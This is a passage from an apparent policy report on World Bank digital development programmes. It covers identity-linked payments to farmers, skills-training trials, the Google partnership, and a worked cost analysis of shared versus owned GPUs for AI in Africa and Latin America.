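1. A farmer applies by phone or through a village agent and gives an identity number. A fingerprint or a code sent to the phone confirms that the number belongs to that person.
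2. The agriculture ministry asks the land registry whether this person farms less than two hectares. The registry can answer yes or no without sending the whole land record.
3. The ministry sends $30 to the farmer's bank or mobile money account, and the farmer pays a fertiliser dealer from it.

With paper records, the same farmer might have to visit two offices and then collect cash from an official who keeps some of it. The digital version can be faster and make theft harder. Other programmes can also reuse the three systems, so a drought payment doesn't need a new register.

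A payment can also fail at any step in this chain. Suppose 95 percent of eligible farmers have an identity number, 90 percent have a correct land record and 90 percent have a working account. If these problems are independent, only 77 percent of farmers get the money (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). A woman who farms land registered in her husband's name may fail the land record step. Agents also remain important, because only 30 percent of agricultural workers report having internet access, according to the World Bank.

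In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a biometric payment system that the government introduced in a random order across 157 subdistricts. Workers on a public jobs programme got their wages faster and lost less to corruption, and the system did not reduce access to the programme. This is good evidence that digital payments can work on a large scale.

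### People without documents

The same three economists found a much worse result in Jharkhand, another Indian state, where the government began to require fingerprint checks before people could collect subsidised food. In a randomised trial, the checks alone did not reduce theft. People who had not previously linked an identity number to their ration card received about 10 percent less food by value. Later reforms used the new records to cut deliveries to shops, which reduced both theft and the amount legitimate recipients got.

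The two states' results suggest that the rules around an identity system matter as much as the technology. Andhra Pradesh did not require biometric payment for everyone, so people without a card could still get their money. A strict rule can appear to save money when it is really turning away intended recipients. Being turned away is a serious risk for the 850 million people who have no official identity document, and for manual workers whose fingerprints have worn down.

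The simplest protection is another way to qualify, such as a paper card or a local official who can vouch for someone. This allows some fraud. If a government pays 100,000 farmers $30 each, a fallback that admits 1,000 false claims costs $30,000, while a strict system that wrongly excludes 5,000 farmers denies them $150,000. A ministry should measure both errors in a small area before it makes digital identity compulsory.

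### Google and open networks

In October 2025 Google and the World Bank Group announced a partnership to build "Open Network Stacks", shared software and rules for connecting public and private services. According to THISDAY's *Google, World Bank Collaborate on AI-powered Infrastructure*, the stacks will cover farming, health care and skills. Google's Gemini models will help people use the services in more than 40 languages, even on simple devices.

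An open network works somewhat like email, where people with different providers can write to each other because the providers follow the same rules. A farmer could use one app to find a tractor listed in another company's app, or to get a soil test from a public laboratory, and no company needs to own the whole market. The identity and payment systems in the previous example could confirm who the farmer is and pay the tractor's owner.

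The partnership builds on the farm platform in Uttar Pradesh that Banga often cites. The pilot, which Google provided for free, reportedly helped thousands of smallholders increase their profits. The claim would be more convincing with a comparison group, because a good harvest or higher crop prices can also raise profits. Thousands of farmers are also a small start in a state with more than 20 million farms.

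As with other foreign models, open rules reduce dependence on Google only if a ministry can replace Gemini without rebuilding the service. Google's charitable arm is also funding a new non-profit, Networks for Humanity, to build shared infrastructure and set up regional laboratories. The non-profit could make the rules more independent of Google, especially if it later finds other donors.

### What skills training achieved

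In GSMA's surveys, a lack of digital skills ranks second among the barriers to mobile internet use, after the cost of handsets. The Bank plans to support both basic digital literacy and training for jobs. A basic course succeeds if people can later send money, find information and recognise a scam, while job training succeeds if its students are more likely to find work, or earn more, than similar people who did not take it.

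In one of the most encouraging trials of job training, researchers taught young job seekers in South Africa to use LinkedIn, a professional networking site. At the end of the programme, 77 percent of those who had the lessons were employed, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't. The lessons were a small addition to an existing job-readiness course, so they were probably cheap. But some of the seven extra people in every 100 who found work may have taken jobs that other applicants would have got.

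A longer course in Nigeria, which trained university graduates in information technology, had a less impressive result. Kevin Croke, Markus Goldstein and Alaka Holla found that two years later, graduates who had been offered the course were 26 percent more likely to work in that sector but no more likely to have a job. Moving between sectors may still help their careers.

Both trials involved people already close to the formal job market. Most offline adults need more basic help, such as learning to use a touchscreen, read a menu or choose a password. Many can't read well, and a computer course would be of little use to farm workers, since only 7 percent of them have access to a computer. Phone shops and mobile money agents may teach offline adults better than a classroom would, because their customers come with a phone in hand and a reason to learn.

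Training often fails because it comes at the wrong time. Someone who takes a course and gets a phone a year later will have forgotten much of it. According to the World Bank, its $100 million grant to Zambia is meant to avoid this by combining broadband, government platforms, digital services and skills in one project. This makes sense for students but is harder to manage. If the network is late, the project's managers should delay the courses too, even if they miss a target for the number of people trained.

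## October 2026: shared computing power for Africa and Latin America

The Bank announced the AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative in Seoul. It wants to make expensive AI chips available to countries that cannot make full use of them on their own. IANS reported that the initiative would offer shared, pay-as-you-go access to GPUs, starting with Africa and Latin America, as an alternative to standalone national data centres.

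The idea had supporters inside the Group well before the launch. In April 2025, Nii Simmonds, a technology adviser, and Obinna Isiadinso, who leads IFC's work on data centres, argued for it in *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa*. They called computing power "key to national sovereignty" and said that sharing it would let poorer countries catch up.

According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's co-location capacity (rentable space in shared data centres) in June 2025, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the capacity of the 500 leading supercomputers.

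### What the Bank has not announced

By early December 2026, the Bank did not appear to have said who would own the GPUs, which countries would host them, who could use them, what an hour of use would cost, how much money the initiative had or when it would start. Without knowing the price and who is eligible, a start-up in Accra can't tell whether the initiative would serve it better than an ordinary cloud company.

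The Bank's existing work gives some idea of what to expect. The World Bank's *Data Infrastructure for AI* (2026), published in May, describes an approach in which private companies own the data centres and IFC helps to finance them. IBRD helps governments become large, reliable customers and finances their use of commercial cloud services. MIGA insures against risks that include a government breaking a long-term promise to buy services. The Group has also studied the market in 15 priority countries.

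If the new initiative works the same way, the main risk will be the promise to buy. Users who pay as they go don't pay for idle machines, but somebody still has to. Suppose a government promises to buy 50,000 GPU-hours a year at $2.50 each, or $125,000 in total. If its ministries use only 20,000 hours, the government pays $6.25 for each hour used.

The Bank's best-known data centre project, a 300-megawatt campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is on a different scale, with enough power for roughly 200,000 high-end GPUs. IFC provided early finance that commercial lenders would not. The World Bank expects the campus to strengthen Malaysia's data sovereignty, but an American company, Vantage Data Centers, owns it, and its location does not determine who can use its GPUs. A Malaysian start-up benefits only if someone there will rent it a few at a price it can afford.

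### Why small AI still needs GPUs

Bank officials have often presented small AI as a way to avoid this kind of spending. Patchamuthu told donors that small AI "does not need massive infrastructure or cutting-edge servers". In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), Indermit Gill said that developing countries could benefit from AI without "large models or big data centers". But the World Bank calls computing capacity critical for both small AI and advanced systems on its data and AI page.

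Both positions are defensible. A leaf classifier runs on a phone, but a developer usually trains it on a GPU first. A voice service for basic phones needs GPUs every time someone calls. A country therefore needs access to GPUs, but not necessarily a data center of its own.

The amount of computing depends enormously on the job. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for every token of text. If a high-end GPU manages 400 trillion useful calculations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, the rule gives these figures:

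| Job | Calculations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.25 | $3 |
| Train the same model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 | 12,500 | $31,000 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $11 million |

These costs are for a single successful run. Developers usually need many attempts, but 50 attempts at the first job would still cost about $150. For most of the adaptation that the Bank recommends, GPUs cost far less than collecting data and paying engineers.

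Serving users is a steadier expense, and the cost of each answer depends on how busy the GPU is. Suppose one GPU can write 5,000 tokens per second when it answers many people at once. It could then produce 45,000 answers of 400 tokens in an hour, at less than a hundredth of a cent each. If only 100 people use it in that hour, each answer costs 2.5 cents.

### When is it cheaper to own a GPU?

An owner pays for a GPU all year, whether or not anyone uses it. A year has 8,760 hours, so

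cost per used hour = yearly cost ÷ (8,760 × share of hours in use)

In 2025 many cloud companies charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU. These prices change quickly, and the rise in memory prices has probably affected them, so the figures below are round assumptions in that range.

Suppose a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and lasts four years. That is $10,000 a year. Interest at 10 percent on the average unpaid balance of $20,000 adds $2,000, electricity $1,500, and staff, space and repairs $2,500. The total is $16,000 a year.

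| Share of hours in use | Cost per used hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.83 |
| 80% | $2.28 |
| 50% | $3.65 |
| 20% | $9.13 |
| 10% | $18.26 |

At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, $16,000 pays for 6,400 hours, so renting is cheaper for anyone who would use the GPU for less than 73 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. The threshold is 91 percent at $2 an hour and 46 percent at $4. A single ministry or university that trains a model now and then will rarely come close to any of these thresholds.

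Sharing keeps GPUs in use more of the time. If ten ministries each needed eight GPUs 15 percent of the time and each bought its own, they would pay $1.28 million a year for 80 GPUs. On average they would use only 12 at once, so a shared pool of 20 might be enough, at $320,000 a year. Those GPUs would be in use 60 percent of the time, and each hour of use would cost about $3. Some ministries would have to wait when several wanted the machines in the same week.

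This is a strong case for sharing computing power rather than running ten separate national facilities, but it doesn't support a new pool as well, because the ministries could rent the same hours from a commercial cloud for about $263,000. The Bank compares its initiative with standalone data centres, which are easy to improve on. A harder test would be to compare it with a voucher that developers could spend at any existing cloud company.

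A large cloud company can also save money by running bigger data centres. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, a paper for the World Bank Group by Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026), explains that bigger centres spread the cost of land, grid connections and cooling over more machines. The World Bank warns that countries lose these savings when they duplicate one another's AI systems, and that small countries lose the most.

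The Bank could still change the result by making credit cheaper. If a company in a risky country pays 20 percent interest, its yearly cost per GPU rises to $18,000 and it needs to keep the GPU busy 82 percent of the time. At 5 percent interest, the threshold falls to 68 percent. Cheaper credit matters more than cheaper electricity in this example, because halving the price of electricity would save only $750 a year.

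### Power cuts, distance, currencies and data laws

If the grid fails 10 percent of the time and the owner has no backup, the GPU is available for only 7,884 hours a year. It then has to be busy for 81 percent of those hours to match the rental price. A power cut during a training run also destroys any unsaved work. Batteries and a generator solve both problems but add to the cost.

Aykut and colleagues warn that data centres could compete with households and small firms for reliable electricity where grids are weak. This is a serious concern for a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts, but much less so for a pool of 1,000 GPUs, which would draw about 1.4 megawatts.

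Distance is a problem mainly for voice calls. A signal from Nairobi to Europe and back takes perhaps 150 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write its answer won't notice that delay, and it makes no difference to training. On a voice call, where the service must transcribe, answer and speak, small delays can add up to an awkward pause. Sending training data abroad is manageable, since ten thousand hours of compressed speech take up about 290 gigabytes, which a 50-megabit connection can upload in 13 hours.

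Americas Quarterly reports that Latin American companies relied for decades on servers in North America or Europe and paid more for less reliable service.

Currency risk favours owning GPUs over renting them. Cloud companies usually charge in dollars, while a ministry's budget is in local money. Suppose a dollar costs 100 shillings when a ministry buys its GPU and 125 a year later. An hour of rented time has gone from 250 shillings to about 313, but the GPU is already paid for. Owning is now cheaper if the GPU is in use more than 58 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. If the ministry borrowed dollars to buy the machine, it loses much of this advantage. The Bank's initiative could help renters by charging in local currency, but then the Bank or the operator would bear the exchange risk.

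Data laws can prevent hospitals from using shared GPUs, whatever the price. If a country forbids hospitals to send patient records abroad, they cannot process those records on GPUs in another country, even a neighbouring one. A regional pool needs either machines in each such country or an agreement between governments about whose courts protect the records. Many projects can avoid the problem by splitting the work. A health ministry could rent GPUs abroad to train a model on public medical text, then run the model on a small server at home so that patients' questions stay in the country.

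Economists at the Bank disagree somewhat with Simmonds and Isiadinso about how much location matters. In *Data as a Commodity*, four of them describe cloud computing as increasingly made up of standard units that a supplier can deliver from anywhere. In *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues apply a trade theory in which countries specialise according to what they have in abundance. On that view, countries without abundant power, land and capital should buy computing from countries that have them, much as they would buy aluminium.

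The comparison with aluminium fails in one respect, because a country that loses its supplier can use its stored metal for a while, but it can't store GPU-hours. The United States accounts for an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank. Some spare capacity elsewhere is therefore worth paying for as insurance, even if it costs more per hour. A health service that keeps a small open-weight model as a backup needs only a few GPUs to run it, not a national data centre.

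### Other ways to get GPUs

The Bank is entering a field that already has private suppliers and several public donors. Cassava Technologies, an African company, rents out Nvidia GPUs in its own data centres and plans more hubs in East, West and North Africa. It is also giving African non-profits access to computing power with the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity.

Cassava's announcement of that scheme includes results in Rwanda from Rising Academies, the maker of Rori. More than 13,000 students gained access to lessons, teachers spent 60 percent less time on grading, and 85 percent of learners said they enjoyed using Rori. These figures are encouraging for the software, but they do not measure the effect of cheaper GPUs. Rising Academies was already running Rori in Ghana before Cassava offered its service.

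Cassava already has the machines for something close to what the Bank describes. The Bank could pay for African developers to use Cassava and its competitors, which would help those companies keep their GPUs in use, or it could finance a new pool that would take customers away from them. A subsidised pool could easily come too late to be needed, as the Bank's rural phone scheme in Guatemala did.

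Others have promised larger sums. At the G20 summit in South Africa in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa. At $40,000 each, that would buy 25,000 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings, staff or electricity. The GPUs would need about 35 megawatts, and Infrastructure Brief's *UAE pledges 1 billion for Africa AI* identifies power supply as the limiting factor. The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme hope to raise $10 billion through their AI 10 Billion Initiative. Both totals are for AI in general, so neither can be converted directly into hours of computing time that a developer can book.

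The World Bank's lending offers a third model. In Mauritania, the expanded regional programme can pay for both machines and the training to use them. But Mauritania has only about five million people, and it will struggle to make full use of many GPUs unless its neighbours can use them too.

India has gone furthest. Aykut and colleagues put its national GPU programme at $1.2 billion. In 2025 it offered approved users high-end GPUs for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Sarvam's language model is one result. India can do this because it has one treasury, one set of data laws and a very large number of engineers. An African pool would have to serve dozens of governments, and the World Bank advises each of them to weigh the costs and benefits of domestic data centres for itself.

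Latin America's needs differ from Africa's. Foreign companies announced about $49 billion of data centre investment in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2016 and September 2025, and $33 billion in Africa, according to figures collected by Aykut and colleagues. Many of these projects will take years to build, and some may never be built. w.media's *Latin America is growing data center capacity faster than any other region* (2026) reports that the growth is concentrated in São Paulo, Querétaro, Santiago and Bogotá. A company in São Paulo hardly needs the Bank's help to find a GPU, and a university in Honduras that does need help could probably use one in Querétaro.

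### Are GPUs really what is missing?

The main objection to the initiative is that poor countries are short of data, skills and paying customers, and that cheap GPUs will stand idle until that changes. Much of the evidence comes from the World Bank itself. In its survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, those that did not use AI most often blamed a lack of knowledge or the cost. Governments most often had trouble with the quality and availability of their data.

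The survey of firms is weaker evidence than it looks. Each firm could choose only one reason from a list that did not include a shortage of computing power, so some of the firms that answered "too expensive" may have meant the cost of computing. In addition, most firms only use AI tools, while the initiative is mainly for the much smaller number of people who build or adapt them.

A partnership in Malawi provides more direct evidence of what adaptation costs. Through agreements with media companies and government agencies, it increased the high-quality audio available in Chichewa, a national language, from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The World Bank gives a preliminary cost of less than $10 an hour, or up to about $100,000 for the recordings. If a developer trained a speech model on all of them, with five passes through the collection and each GPU processing 50 hours of audio per hour,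 the job would take 1,000 GPU-hours and cost $2,500, so the data would cost up to 40 times as much as the computing.

Most African languages have less than ten hours of usable audio with a clear licence, so a developer given a free GPU would have almost no data to use it on. Even in Malawi, the recordings are available only for non-commercial use until the partnership sets up its planned paid subscription, so a start-up with a free GPU could still lack permission to use them.

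The objection has good replies. People learn to train models through practice, and a student without an international payment card may be unable to spend even $10 at a foreign cloud company. Some useful projects, such as building a small language model from scratch or running a national voice service, need far more computing power than fine-tuning does. If several good tools become popular at once, countries will want the capacity sooner than anyone can build it.

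These replies justify access to GPUs more than buying them. A student needs a few hours of GPU time and a way to pay in local currency. A voice service can rent GPUs until it has enough callers to keep one busy. A government has a strong reason to own GPUs only if it has sensitive records, steady heavy use or a real fear of losing foreign suppliers.

The World Bank's *LAC AI Accelerator* could help find users for the shared computing power. It invites teams in Latin America and the Caribbean to propose uses of AI, helps them test the best ones rigorously, and gives governments evidence for deciding whether to expand or drop them. If the Bank gave GPU-hours to teams that passed such a test, the computing power would go to uses that had already been checked. The accelerator is particularly interested in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can use far more computing power than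 a chatbot that answers one question.

The Bank could also base the amount of hardware it finances on demand. At the prices assumed above, $1 million would rent 400,000 GPU-hours. The same money would cover about 16 GPUs for four years, which could supply almost 550,000 hours if used constantly, but only about 164,000 if used 30 percent of the time. Renting first would cost little if the sceptics are wrong, because heavy use would give the Bank and private lenders a reason to pay for machines. If developers used only half the rented hours, the Bank would still have $500,000 for recordings, labelled photographs and teachers.
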